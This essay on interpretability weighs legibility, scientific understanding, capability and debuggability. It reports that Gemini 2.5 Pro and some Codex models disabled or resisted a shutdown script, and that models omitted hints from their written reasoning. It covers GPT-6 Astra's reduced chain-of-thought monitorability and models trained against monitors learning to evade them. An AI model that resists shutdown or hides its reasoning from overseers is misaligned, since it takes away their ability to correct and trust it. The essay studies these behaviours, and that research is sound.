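Sometimes the simplest method doesn't require examining the model's internals. Researchers at Google DeepMind gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and told it that it would be shut down before it had finished. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. Reading the reasoning gave them an explanation that anyone could follow, and changing the prompt gave them a causal test of it. Some of OpenAI's Codex models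 have occasionally resisted shutdown even with that clarification, so the explanation may not hold for every model.

A proxy task can be badly chosen. A lie detector that reacts only to phrases such as "I should lie now" will score well on transcripts full of them but miss a model that lies without using them. Researchers therefore have to keep checking the task against the goal. The reconstruction score failed as a proxy because nobody could say how small the error had to be for an autoencoder to be useful.

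Orgad and colleagues propose similar standards. They want researchers to show that a method outperforms prompting and fine-tuning, works across settings and random seeds, and does not damage the model's other abilities. They also ask for explanations that are useful to the intended audience. If that audience needs to know what happens inside the model, prompting would not be a fair competitor on this last standard. The third step of the rule therefore depends on the first, because a simpler method is one that achieves the same goal with less effort.

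### Two scoreboards

The blogger yogesh objects that the programme judges projects in two ways, by whether researchers have learned something about how a model works and by whether an intervention has improved a chosen metric. A project can in theory succeed at both, but he argues that in practice the metric takes priority because improving it is much easier to demonstrate than learning something. Studying internals also takes extra work, and researchers who do it must compete against methods that ignore internals. He therefore expects the projects that survive to be those that beat the baselines, whether or not they taught anybody anything. He concludes that researchers should commit either to understanding the model or to improving the metric.

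AxBench shows why the worry is reasonable. Prompting gets the best steering scores, but it reveals nothing about how Gemma represents a concept. A laboratory that allocated resources by these scores alone would soon stop training autoencoders, including those that might have led to unexpected findings.

Nanda replies that curiosity-driven research can be very powerful and that his programme leaves room for it. Researchers start in a promising setting, such as the transcripts from Gemini 3's reinforcement learning, and follow whatever interests them. After a fixed period, ideally two weeks, they look for an objective task to test whether they have found something true and useful. The task can be as modest as predicting the effect of a certain intervention. If they can't find one, they try another approach or another problem.

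A steering experiment can test how well steering controls a model or whether researchers have labelled a feature correctly, depending on the comparison. To test control, researchers should compare steering with prompting. To test the label, they should check whether steering the feature produces the effect its label implies and whether steering other features does not. Prompting may control the model much better than steering, but that would not show that the label is wrong.

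But by the reply's standard, findings must be useful as well as true, and a finding can be true without being useful. The account of modular addition took a great deal of manual work and yielded accurate predictions about a network that nobody needed. A strict two-week limit might well have ended that work. Orgad and colleagues want practical use to be a central standard, but one of their examples supports patience. In 2021, Geva and colleagues described MLP blocks as a memory of keys and values without recommending any use for the idea, and later researchers based model editing methods on it. Google DeepMind's team is divided over how much undirected science the field needs, but it thinks researchers already favour such work because they enjoy it. That is an empirical claim about the field. A researcher with ambitious aims could accept the rule of testing predictions while rejecting the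 deadline.

### Six methods and four goals

The table below compares six methods. Activation-to-language methods include natural language autoencoders and activation oracles. In circuit tracing, researchers search for circuits, and Barez and colleagues distinguish circuits for a general ability, which researchers test on a whole dataset, from circuits for a single query. A scientist will usually want a circuit for a general ability, while someone disputing one decision needs the circuit for that query.

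| Method | Legibility | Scientific understanding | Capability enhancement | Debuggability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probes | Limited: a probe reports one property, chosen in advance, and gives no reasons | Limited: it shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it | Good: it is cheap enough to supply rewards throughout training | Good for detecting a known fault, poor for correcting it, because its direction may steer badly |
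| Sparse autoencoders | Fair: features have short labels, but even random networks yield features with high-scoring labels | Good for unexpected hypotheses, poor as an inventory, because features change between training runs | Weak so far: steering usually trails prompting, and features made poor rewards for a robot | Fair: they can suggest where a fault lies, but absorption leaves gaps in coverage |
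| Circuit tracing | Poor for most readers, who would need to know what the components are | Strong: it proposes intermediate steps that researchers can test, though several circuits may fit | Indirect: induction heads gave designers a test for new architectures, but not a design | Good for tracing a fault, though backup components may take over after a repair |
| Steering | Poor: it changes an answer without explaining it | Good as a test of whether a direction has the expected effect | Limited: stronger steering made models worse at following instructions | Good for diagnosis and rough correction, but side effects can violate preservation |
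| Activation-to-language methods | Strong: they produce ordinary sentences, although some of these are false | Useful for hypotheses only, since nobody can trace a sentence to a part of the activation | Little evidence: researchers have mainly used them to examine models | Good for leads, which researchers then have to confirm by other means |
| Formal verification | Poor: a counterexample may be easy to read, but a proof seldom gives a reason people can use | Fair: it can test an explanation on every input in a domain, but someone has to supply the explanation | None directly: a verifier checks a model without improving it | Strongest for certification, but only for small networks and precise claims |

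A natural language autoencoder is better for legibility, while a verifier is better for debuggability. The autoencoder gives an auditor readable sentences but no guarantees, and the verifier can give her a proof without showing why it holds. Barez and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which a system could pass standard tests of activation-to-language methods without access to the model's internals, so a high score on these tests may not show that the text came from the activation.

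Probes are more useful than circuit tracing for capability enhancement, but less useful for scientific understanding. A developer can use a probe's score as a reward, as Goodfire did, without learning how the model recognises a false claim. A scientist would prefer a circuit that explained the recognition, even if it took weeks to find and didn't improve the model.

The choice between a sparse autoencoder and a probe depends on whether the researcher already knows what to look for. The autoencoder is better for searching for an unexpected representation, and the probe is better for monitoring a known one. The better method can also change between stages of debugging. On AxBench, the probe was much better than the autoencoder at detecting a concept but worse at steering with it, so an engineer might sensibly use a probe to detect a fault and steer with a different direction to correct it.

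## Does debuggability include legibility and understanding?

Somani claims that debuggability "subsumes" legibility and scientific understanding. If he is right, researchers who pursue it will achieve the other two along the way. That would be surprising, because a verifier is the best tool for certification but seldom gives a reason that people can use. Somani doesn't set out a full argument for the claim, but it would have to run roughly like this:

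1. Anyone who can localise, repair and certify a behaviour has a true causal account of it.
2. People can understand that account.
3. Debuggability therefore delivers both scientific understanding and legibility.

### Includes, requires and benefits from

The argument needs debuggability to include understanding, which is easy to confuse with two weaker claims:

| Claim | Meaning | What would refute it |
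|---|---|---|
| Debuggability includes understanding | Every success at debugging also meets the scientist's standard | Someone localises, repairs and certifies a behaviour without meeting that standard |
| Debuggability requires understanding | Nobody can debug a model without knowing something about its mechanisms | Someone succeeds at all three stages with no such knowledge |
| Debuggability benefits from understanding | Such knowledge makes debugging quicker or more likely to succeed | A fair comparison shows that it makes no difference |

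The same distinctions apply to legibility. Debuggability requires a little understanding by definition, because localising a fault means knowing which mechanism produces it. But this does not show that debuggability includes understanding, because a plumber can know which valve is leaking without understanding the whole heating system.

### Repairs without a mechanism

In 2015 users found that Google's image-recognition software often labelled photographs of Black people as gorillas. In *EIS II* (2023), Stephen Casper turns this into a parable. Alice, a very skilled interpretability researcher, finds neurons and weights that seem to process human and gorilla faces, and writes a paper with five kinds of evidence for her account. When another researcher edits the model as the account suggests, it starts labelling many gorillas as humans. Bob, who knows nothing about neural networks, looks at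 the training data and notices how few Black people it contains. He suggests retraining the model on more representative data, and this mostly fixes the fault without side effects.

The gap in the data was real, but Casper chose how the story ends, so the story isn't evidence of how often Bob's approach works better than Alice's. It does illustrate how someone can make a repair without knowing the mechanism. Bob's success doesn't refute the first premise, because he didn't localise the fault in the network or certify the result. He also had a causal explanation of sorts, but it was about the training data.

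A commenter on the post adds that Google's actual solution, at least as of 2018, was to stop labelling anything as a gorilla. This achieves removal completely, which is easy to certify without examining any weights because the software can no longer output the label. But it violates preservation, since the software now fails on every photograph of a real gorilla. Understanding the mechanism would have helped mainly with keeping the correct labels.

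Goodfire's *On optimism for interpretability* describes a wider kind of debugging, with tools that trace bad behaviour to parts of the model and to sets of training data. Bob's work would be a simple case of tracing bad behaviour to training data. If debugging includes many such cases, it reveals less about the network itself.

For evidence from real models, there is a study from August 2026. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten faults in small open models. The faults included deception, compliance with jailbreaks, and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's mistaken belief. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods that had to run in about 30 minutes on one GPU. They saw a method's scores on three to five benchmarks,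 but never the test questions. The score on each benchmark was

share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score),

and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closes 50% of the gap on one benchmark and 2% on another gets √(0.5 × 0.02) = 10%, although the ordinary average is 26%. The agents therefore had to improve every benchmark. For all ten faults, the top method also beat the original model on a further benchmark that the agents had not known about.

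Most of the fixes did not use the models' internals. Of the 1,601 methods the agents proposed, 56% mainly trained the model to imitate good answers, and 28% trained it to prefer good answers to bad ones. In a separate early experiment, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 but could only supply training data. After training on about 2,400 examples, the model scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

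Internals did play a part in some methods. About 24% of all methods used steering, and on jailbreaks the agents combined ordinary fine-tuning with edits to a direction associated with refusal. In the main search for a remedy for sycophancy, the share that used steering was 74%. The winning method there steered a copy of the model away from sycophancy and then trained the model to match the copy's predictions. Chen and colleagues repeated this search with fewer techniques allowed:

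| What the agents could use | Share of the gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|
| Imitation of any training data they could construct | 4.5% |
| The same, plus training the model to match a frozen copy of itself | 18.7% |
| Any technique, including steering | 26.4% |

The agents achieved most of the improvement without using the model's internals, and steering probably accounts for much of the rest. This is modest evidence that access to internals helps with repair. Chen and colleagues ran each condition only once, and the unrestricted agents could also use techniques other than steering. Steering a model away from sycophancy also doesn't require knowing how the model produces it.

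The best method for deception used interpretability differently, taking one of its findings as a rule of thumb. It closed 82% of the gap by training the model to correct false statements and accept true ones, with pairs of examples that differed only in whether the statement was true. The agent trained only the attention layers to avoid disturbing the model's knowledge, citing earlier research that located factual recall in MLP blocks. Hase and colleagues found that tracing a fact does not show where to edit it, so this restriction may not have helped.

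None of these repairs was guaranteed to work generally or to leave the model's other abilities intact. The check on other abilities rejected a method only if the new score's 95% confidence interval was entirely below the old one's. If the old interval was 58% to 62% and the new one 55% to 59%, the method would pass even though the model had probably become slightly worse. The check also covered only mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions. In one test, agents optimised for a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing. Their best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark, but it closed only 2% on a second and widened the gap by 12% on a third. Anthropic's website uses the study's first title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and limits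 the claim to well-characterised failures.

The study is good evidence that engineers can often reduce a fault without finding its mechanism. Somani can accept this, since he claims only that people who complete all three stages have a causal account. He might even see the lack of a certificate as a reason to go further than these agents did.

### What a certified repair leaves unexplained

As the work on editing facts showed, a successful repair doesn't confirm that the behaviour was located correctly. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this with truthfulness in Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model with 1,024 attention heads. They followed an earlier method that trains a probe on every head, picks the 16 heads whose probes best separate true answers from false ones, and steers the model at those heads. This worked much better than steering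 16 random heads the same way, which seemed to show that the chosen heads were special.

Wang and Veitch then used training to search for the best edit at a given set of heads. At the 16 chosen heads, the best edit made the model about as truthful and informative as training that wasn't restricted to particular heads. But the best edits at random heads were often just as good. Of 24 heads sampled at random, five each worked as well on their own, and the probes had not singled out any of those five. The chosen heads' original advantage had come largely from a weak steering method that happened to suit them. The experiment covers one concept in one model, but it extends the lesson of fact editing to a broader trait.

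Somani would reply that he treats localisation as a separate stage with its own tests. A counterexample to the first premise therefore has to pass all three stages. Imagine a network that adds two digits from 0 to 9 and gets the sum wrong whenever the first digit is 9. One unit is active on exactly those ten pairs. An engineer sets its output to zero, which corrects the ten wrong answers and cannot affect the other 90, where the output was already zero. She then runs all 100 pairs to certify the repair.

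She now knows which unit caused the wrong sums. But she doesn't know whether the network adds the digits or looks up the answer in a memorised table, which is the first thing a scientist would ask. Debuggability therefore includes some causal knowledge, but not scientific understanding of the behaviour.

Somani could strengthen his standard by requiring proof of equivalence under a stated set of interventions as well as on a stated set of inputs. He hopes eventually to replace parts of a network with symbolic programs and prove that each program is equivalent in this sense to the part it replaces. A proof that covered enough interventions would also distinguish addition from table lookup, so it would come close to what a scientist wants. The first premise is much more plausible under this stronger standard, but the engineer would have to do the scientist's work before she could certify a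 simple repair.

Somani also accepts several explanations of one behaviour, whereas a scientist may want to know which one the network uses. He expects the final product to be a patchwork of local explanations. A mathematician who commented on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* asked what would happen if researchers could explain a model on each of many small sets of inputs but had no explanation that covered them all. An engineer could certify repairs on each set and not mind lacking a general explanation, though that explanation might be what a scientist wants most.

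### A proof of ten million lines

The second premise, that people can understand the account, is weaker. Suppose a verifier proves that a repaired model always picks the right name on its bounded domain, and the proof has ten million lines, most of them bounds on the value of one unit in one case. A short program checks every line, so the repair is certified. At ten lines a minute, a person would need about 16,700 hours to read the proof, or more than eight years of full-time work, and might still have no idea why the model works.

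One reply is that the result is easy to understand even if the proof is not. The statement "This model always picks the right name in these sentences" is clear, and it lets a reader predict the model's answers perfectly within that domain, which is very useful to an auditor. But it does not explain why the model gives any particular answer or help the reader predict what the model will do with other sentences.

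Debuggability more plausibly requires a legible specification. Someone has to decide which behaviour counts as a fault and which inputs matter, and if she misunderstands her own definitions, the proof will guarantee the wrong thing. But she doesn't have to understand the mechanism, because software could find it, alter it and prove the result. The mechanism might be a direction in activation space that nobody has named.

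Some of the explanations Somani has in mind would be readable. His example is an attention head that helps to break text into paragraphs, with a rule for which preceding tokens it attends to. More generally, he wants to divide a computation into "local programs", each consisting of conditions on the input and the simple arithmetic the network performs when they hold. A person could read one program, but a sizeable domain might need millions. Understanding a network can sometimes shorten a proof about it, though in the work on compact proofs the shorter proofs also guaranteed less.

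Somani's own post undermines the second premise more directly. He writes that how to present verified results to human operators is an important but "orthogonal" problem, and that debuggability doesn't depend on solving it. If so, an engineer can achieve debuggability in full without producing anything an operator can read. Orgad and colleagues also call understandability orthogonal to faithfulness, because an accurate explanation may still be unusable. Legibility thus helps with debugging, since engineers work faster with mechanisms they can name, but debuggability does not include legibility.

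### Understanding that repairs nothing

Understanding doesn't include debuggability either. When grandmasters learned new concepts from AlphaZero, there was no fault to repair. Even where there is a fault, a good explanation may not lead to a remedy. For example, Gao and colleagues' explanation of a bracket counter lets readers work out why the obvious repair would fail.

The counter compares the share of opening brackets among the tokens so far with a threshold. In a list of n tokens, this share is 2/n if the model needs to close two brackets and 1/n if it needs to close one. To handle lists of 10 to 40 tokens correctly, the threshold would have to be below 2/40 = 0.05, so that the model closes both brackets in the longest nested lists, and above 1/10 = 0.1, so that it does not add a second bracket to the shortest flat ones. No number meets both conditions, so lowering the threshold enough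 to fix the long nested lists would cause errors on the short flat ones.

An engineer who knew this could stop adjusting the threshold and look for a change that takes the list's length into account. The explanation would save her some work by ruling out a class of repairs, but she would still have to find a repair that works.

### Gao's debugger

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao treats understanding as the basis for debugging. He compares today's methods to debugging with print statements, where a programmer adds a line that displays some value, runs the program and tries to infer what went wrong. Each attempt reveals very little and can mislead. A real debugger lets the programmer inspect the running program, and she may immediately discover several false assumptions she did not know she was making. Mechanistic understanding would do the same for someone investigating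 a model.

Somani treats understanding as a result of debugging, while Gao thinks it is what makes good debugging possible. Gao says that understanding makes the work much easier, which doesn't imply that nobody can debug without it, so the ten repairs by automated researchers are compatible with his claim. The repairs also don't resolve his main worry, that a remedy nobody understands may stop working without warning. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether their improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

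A commenter on Gao's post objected that Gao had justified ambitious interpretability by talking about debugging, and that "a vision for debugging would look quite different." The commenter doesn't describe that vision, but Somani's proposal could be one example. In it, a person debugging a model starts with a known failure and a limited set of inputs, and can stop once she has certified the repair. Gao wants to understand the entire network, partly to find out whether it has a problem such as scheming that its behaviour does not reveal, so he has no known failure to start from.

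The objection is fair as a point about priorities, because explaining every neuron first is hard to justify if the aim is to repair known faults, especially when changes to the training data may be enough. Gao's argument is stronger for faults that nobody has found yet. Another commenter argued that ambitious interpretability could eventually let engineers correct a problem "at the root", but thought existing approaches might need ten years of effort.

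### Actionability as a rival umbrella

Orgad and colleagues propose a different way to unite the field's purposes, which they call actionability. Interpretability work is actionable if its insights about a model guide actions towards some objective outside interpretability. An action is a decision that people would not have made without the insight. They rate work on two scales. Concreteness is how precisely the work specifies an action, from a vague remark that it "could inform safety research" to full instructions. Validation is how much evidence there is that the action helps.

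Orgad and colleagues rate the original work on the name-choosing circuit low on both concreteness and testing, because it recommended no specific action, though it laid the groundwork for later research. Some proposals for making training or deployment more efficient are concrete but untested. Model editing and the activation analysis in Anthropic's audit of Claude score high on both scales.

Actionability covers much that debuggability excludes. A developer can use an estimate of each training example's influence to find and remove mislabelled data, without identifying any mechanism in the network. A clinician who learns that a model relies too heavily on patients' demographic details may override it, which changes what happens to the patient without changing the model. Signs of uncertainty inside a model can help an operator decide when to pass a question to another model. Orgad and colleagues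 cite a system that matched GPT-4 at up to 98% lower cost by routing questions according to uncertainty. They also count as actionable better architectures, evidence for regulators, and the chess concepts that grandmasters learned from AlphaZero.

They also list surgical repairs among five areas where they think interpretability has a particular advantage, though they concede that such repairs are not yet fully practical. Their highest level of validation requires systematic evidence of a useful outcome rather than certification, so a repair that passes good tests can qualify even if nobody can prove that it always works. Actionability is therefore much easier to achieve than debuggability, but less useful to someone who needs a guarantee against an attacker.

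The definition also fits automated research oddly, because it refers to decisions made by people. If an AI agent finds a direction for sycophancy and uses it to retrain a model, as some agents in the 2026 study did, no person has acted on the insight. Orgad and colleagues could easily widen the definition to include agents, but then work could be actionable even if people understood neither the insight nor the repair.

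Actionability works better than debuggability as a general category because its supporters claim less for it. It covers many uses of legibility and most uses of interpretability for building better models. Its supporters acknowledge that research without an immediate use can still be valuable, and they do not treat scientific understanding as a by-product of another goal. But actionability does not rank the goals it covers, so a laboratory that could fund only one project would still have to choose between a cheaper model, a clearer explanation for clinicians and a certified repair.

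## Does a capability goal lead to opaque models?

Suppose a laboratory always chooses the stronger or cheaper model over the clearer explanation and the certified repair. Somani asserts, in a single sentence, that capability as the only goal favours systems that are "maximally effective and maximally opaque". Opacity is the degree to which a model's computation resists human understanding, even with access to its internals. Somani presents debuggability as a way to resist this drift, but he doesn't explain why the drift would happen. The missing argument is probably this:

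1. Developers keep whichever design performs best.
2. Legible designs perform worse than opaque ones.
3. Nothing else rewards developers for legibility.
4. Models therefore become less legible with each round of selection.

If legibility had no effect on performance, selection for capability would leave it to chance, and models might become more legible in one generation and less legible in the next. Selection would make models "maximally" opaque only if even a very opaque model still gained performance by losing its remaining legibility.

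### When the most legible design wins

Legibility can itself improve performance, because engineers find and fix faults more easily in a model they understand. Take four invented designs, scored on arbitrary scales, and let b be the number of capability points that each unit of legibility eventually adds through better debugging. Then

total = capability + b × legibility.

| Design | Capability | Legibility | Total if b = 1 | Total if b = 2.5 | Total if b = 3 |
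|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 8 | 78 | 90 | 94 |
| B | 75 | 6 | 81 | 90 | 93 |
| C | 80 | 4 | 84 | 90 | 92 |
| D | 85 | 2 | 87 | 90 | 91 |

A developer who ignores debugging picks D, the least legible design. Each step down the table gains 5 points of capability and loses 2 units of legibility, so the ranking of the designs reverses when b is above 5/2 = 2.5. At b = 3, the developer picks the most legible design, even though they still care only about capability.

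A model in the middle can also have the highest total. If the first four units of legibility add 3 points each and any further units add only 1 each, the totals are 86, 89, 92 and 91. A developer who cares only about capability would then pick C, which is fairly opaque but not the most opaque.

Debugging takes months, so a developer who compares the designs on a benchmark in the week that training ends sees only the capability column and picks D, even if b is 3. Nobody has measured b for a real model, so the argument has to rely on evidence about each of its premises.

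### Does legibility cost performance?

The weight-sparse transformers of Gao and colleagues are the clearest case where a capability goal would lead to more opaque models, because they need 100 to 1,000 times the usual computation. At that rate, a training run that normally costs $1 million would cost between $100 million and $1 billion. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao accepts that the approach cannot itself scale to the most advanced models. But this is a limit of one method, and another may need less computation.

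In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), Duke University computer scientist Cynthia Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy generally requires opacity. One of her examples is COMPAS, a proprietary system that American courts have used to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Three short rules based on age, sex and prior offences were about as accurate. Rudin argues that when many different models fit the data almost equally well, at least one is likely to be simple.

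Most of Rudin's evidence comes from tables of data whose columns already mean something to people, such as age or number of convictions. A language model starts from tokens and has to build its own concepts, and nobody has found a short list of rules that can translate a paragraph or write a program. Rudin also concedes that interpretable models take more computation and expertise to build, and that companies can profit from keeping a model secret. So a developer in a hurry may not look for a legible model, even where one would be just as accurate.

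### Written reasoning as a by-product

Language models are one case where pursuing capability made models easier to understand. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, perhaps 100 in a large one, and some problems need more steps than that. Since 2024, developers have trained models to write intermediate results as text, called the chain of thought, and to read it back before continuing. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* calls this "purely a capabilities play" that happened to be very good for safety, because people can read the text.

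In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called the monitoring of models' written reasoning imperfect but promising, and recommended that developers use it. The paper's 41 authors included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Neel Nanda. They warned that this opportunity might be fragile, and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect monitorability, which is the degree to which an overseer can identify things about a model's actions, such as whether it intends harm.

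One reason for the fragility is that developers chose text because it worked, not because people can read it, so they could abandon it if something else worked better. Written reasoning also gives readers less understanding than it appears to, because a readable account can leave out what decided the answer. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic gave models hints about the answers to test questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%.

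In a more worrying test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), one OpenAI model checked records of another's actions for violations. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full written reasoning. According to Exame, OpenAI's documentation gives neither the number of records nor a reason for the difference, so the result may not generalise. It does show that giving an overseer additional readable text can make it miss more violations. In other tests, however, reading the reasoning exposed problems that monitors of actions alone had missed.

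### Reasoning in vectors

A text token from a vocabulary of 50,000 conveys at most log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits, whereas an internal vector of 4,096 numbers at 16-bit precision takes up 65,536 bits. A model that could feed the vector back into its lower layers, without first reducing it to a token, might keep much more of its intermediate result. Feeding vectors back this way is called latent reasoning, and some researchers call the vectors "neuralese".

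A looped transformer does a limited version of it by running some of its layers several times before it produces the next token. The number of layers of processing per token is then

depth = layers outside the loop + passes × layers in the loop.

Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a four-layer model that runs its two middle layers three times, for a depth of 2 + 3 × 2 = 8. The model produces no text between these passes, so a reader sees only what it writes after all eight steps.

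Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*, reports studies in which looped transformers matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Developers have a reason to want these savings, because business customers have been complaining about their bills. Hiding a model's reasoning also has a commercial advantage, because it makes it harder for competitors to train their own models on the written steps.

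But a developer seeking capability would not add loops without limit. A loop reuses the same weights, so it gives a model more computation but no more room to store knowledge. With a fixed compute budget, more passes per token also mean fewer tokens, and Astral Codex Ten infers that there is a best balance between the two. Models also learn to reason in words partly from human writing, and there is no comparable supply of reasoning in vectors to learn from.

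*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* includes a summary of research on looped models. An AI model wrote the summary, and the post's author had mostly not checked it against the papers. According to the summary, one model with 3.5 billion parameters averaged 32 passes in training, while the largest looped model so far, with 20 billion, used only two. Researchers usually find that, for the same amount of computation, extra parameters help more than extra passes. If that remains true of larger models, developers who want only capability will stop at a few loops, and their models will still need written reasoning for hard problems.

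Interpretability tools such as probes need controls before anyone relies on them to replace the lost text. In *When Depth Adds Nothing*, Fatima trained probes at every pass of a looped model with only 2.3 million parameters, on a task where the input sometimes leaked the answer. The probes scored an AUROC of 1.0, but so did probes on the model before reinforcement learning and probes on the input alone. The high score was therefore no evidence of what happened in the loop. The model is too small to settle whether probes could replace readable reasoning in larger models.

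### Why monitorability fell in GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 The Information, a technology publication, reported that OpenAI had used looping in its new model, GPT-6 Astra. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, said that, if true, this might be the worst single development for AI safety so far (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). Pachocki replied that the depth of OpenAI's current models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, pointed out that looping does not by itself suppress written reasoning. Any model that does more work per token may write less, including larger models that don't use looping.

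A factor of two could still matter. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites experiments in which about 1.3 times as many layers doubled the length of problem a model could solve without writing anything down. At that rate, doubling the layers would double the problem length about 2.6 times (ln 2 / ln 1.3), making it about six times as long. The researchers are not very confident in the 1.3, and repeated layers probably help less than new ones. Greenblatt also worried that OpenAI might have a "dial" for the number of passes and could turn it up later under competitive pressure.

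When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that monitorability had fallen compared with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the details. Another model, acting as the monitor, answered questions about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had influenced its answer or whether it had cheated on a coding task. The score combines two rates:

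score = share of true cases detected × share of false cases cleared.

A monitor's score is the share of cheating it detects multiplied by the share of honest work it clears, so a monitor that detects 90% of cheating and clears 80% of honest work scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0. Monitors that read only the written reasoning scored lower on Astra than on Sol for most lengths of reasoning. Monitors that saw everything also scored lower on Astra, but those that saw only the actions scored higher, so Astra was not harder to oversee in every respect.

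The looped architecture attracted the headlines, but it is one of several explanations. Most of the gap came from Astra writing less, sometimes almost nothing. When OpenAI compared reasoning of the same length, much of the gap closed, although it persisted in a few tests. A customer who pays per token would consider shorter reasoning an improvement.

Astra also needs written reasoning less often. AISI found that, without writing any steps, Astra solves half of the mathematics problems that take humans 30.9 minutes, while Sol solves half of those that take 3.6 minutes. AISI warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. Looping could have contributed to the difference, as could a better base model.

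Third, Astra is much better than Sol at following instructions about what its written reasoning may contain, which makes the reasoning less trustworthy as evidence. AISI found that Astra complied 93% of the time and Sol 48%. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treated models' weakness at this as a safeguard. Reinforcement learning at that time reduced the ability by more than a factor of ten, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, but in Astra the ability grew during reinforcement learning.

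OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not significantly reward or penalise the reasoning itself, and quite confident that architecture does not explain the increase in control. Its claim about architecture does not cover the increase in what Astra can do without writing. Two months later, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reported that better base models and some architectural changes improve unwritten reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase control. OpenAI expects monitoring to become harder as models become more intelligent. It acknowledges that unwritten reasoning and control are imperfect proxies for monitorability.

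Some of the fall may also be due to the measurement. The monitor was GPT-5.6 Sol, which may be better at interpreting its own style of reasoning than Astra's, and OpenAI found cases where the monitor and the grader simply disagreed. The release also reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. If those flags depended partly on written reasoning, some of that improvement could be misbehaviour that the monitor missed.

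The episode supports Somani's conclusion more than the argument for it. As far as anyone outside OpenAI can tell, legibility declined because a more capable model needed to write less, without anyone having to choose an opaque design over a legible one. Monitorability fell even though OpenAI was not pursuing capability alone. It says that preserving monitorability is a core goal of its research, and it reportedly limited the use of looping for that reason.

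### Training on an interpretability signal

A laboratory that values interpretability can also make its models more opaque, if it trains them on what its tools report. Suppose a detector looks for some kind of bad behaviour, and training penalises whatever it finds:

reported rate = true rate × share detected.

| | True rate | Share detected | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 90% | 9% |
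| After training that corrects the behaviour | 1% | 90% | 0.9% |
| After training that weakens the detector | 9% | 10% | 0.9% |

The training procedure cannot distinguish between the cases in the last two rows. In the bottom row, the model behaves almost as badly as before, and the developer can no longer tell. One of the models tested in *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) had become harder to monitor after being trained against a monitor.

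This is the background to a dispute over Goodfire's plan to choose which parts of each training update a model learns. Critics call training on an interpretability technique "the most forbidden technique", because many safety researchers accept that it eventually makes the technique unreliable. They argue that choosing among the parts of an update would be safe only if the developers knew every part and had labelled each one correctly. Since the developers don't, the critics say, the model will learn whatever the training still rewards through the parts they have missed or misunderstood.

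Tom McGrath of Goodfire accepts that simply training against a probe fails in this way, but says small changes to the method have worked. In the hallucination experiment, the probe read a frozen copy of the model and kept working through billions of tokens of training. To McGrath's surprise, it could still detect hallucinations in the trained model's own activations. He therefore thinks a blanket ban would stop researchers from finding methods that work.

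A separate objection is that a tool used to shape a model can no longer test it independently. Dario Amodei has suggested keeping interpretability as an independent check on finished models. McGrath proposes using different tools for training and testing. Training tools run constantly, so they must use little compute, as sparse autoencoders do. A final test happens once, so it can use slower methods such as activation oracles or AI agents that investigate the model. McGrath admits that most current tools share assumptions about how networks represent things, which limits how independent they can be. He also says all such solutions are still hypothetical and would need extensive testing before anyone used them on a leading model.

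Some people outside Goodfire defend the general idea of rewarding internal states. One argument draws an analogy with human compassion. People seem to find it rewarding to believe that a friend is happy, even a distant friend they cannot see. Something in the brain therefore rewards an internal state, yet people do not usually learn to cheat this reward, and compassion lasts into old age. If the analogy holds, there is a safe way to reward internal states. The argument's proponent thinks that finding it would require a theory nobody has yet, and that Goodfire is probably working on something else.

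The critics are right about the incentive, but Goodfire's results count against the claim that every version must fail quickly. The hallucination experiment covered one modest model and one fault. McGrath reports similar results from other experiments, in which models have not so far learned to evade the company's methods under training, but his essay gives no details. These results don't show what a more capable model would do under longer training. The outcome also depends on how heavily the developer optimizes against the signal. A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* notes that using a signal to compare methods damages it more slowly than training on it does. A developer who uses a detector once to choose among eight finished models applies log₂ 8 = 3 bits of selection, whereas reinforcement learning uses the detector thousands of times.

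Avoiding direct pressure on a model's written reasoning doesn't guarantee that the reasoning stays informative either. Astra's became less informative without significant direct pressure, if OpenAI's account is right.

### Who would reward legibility?

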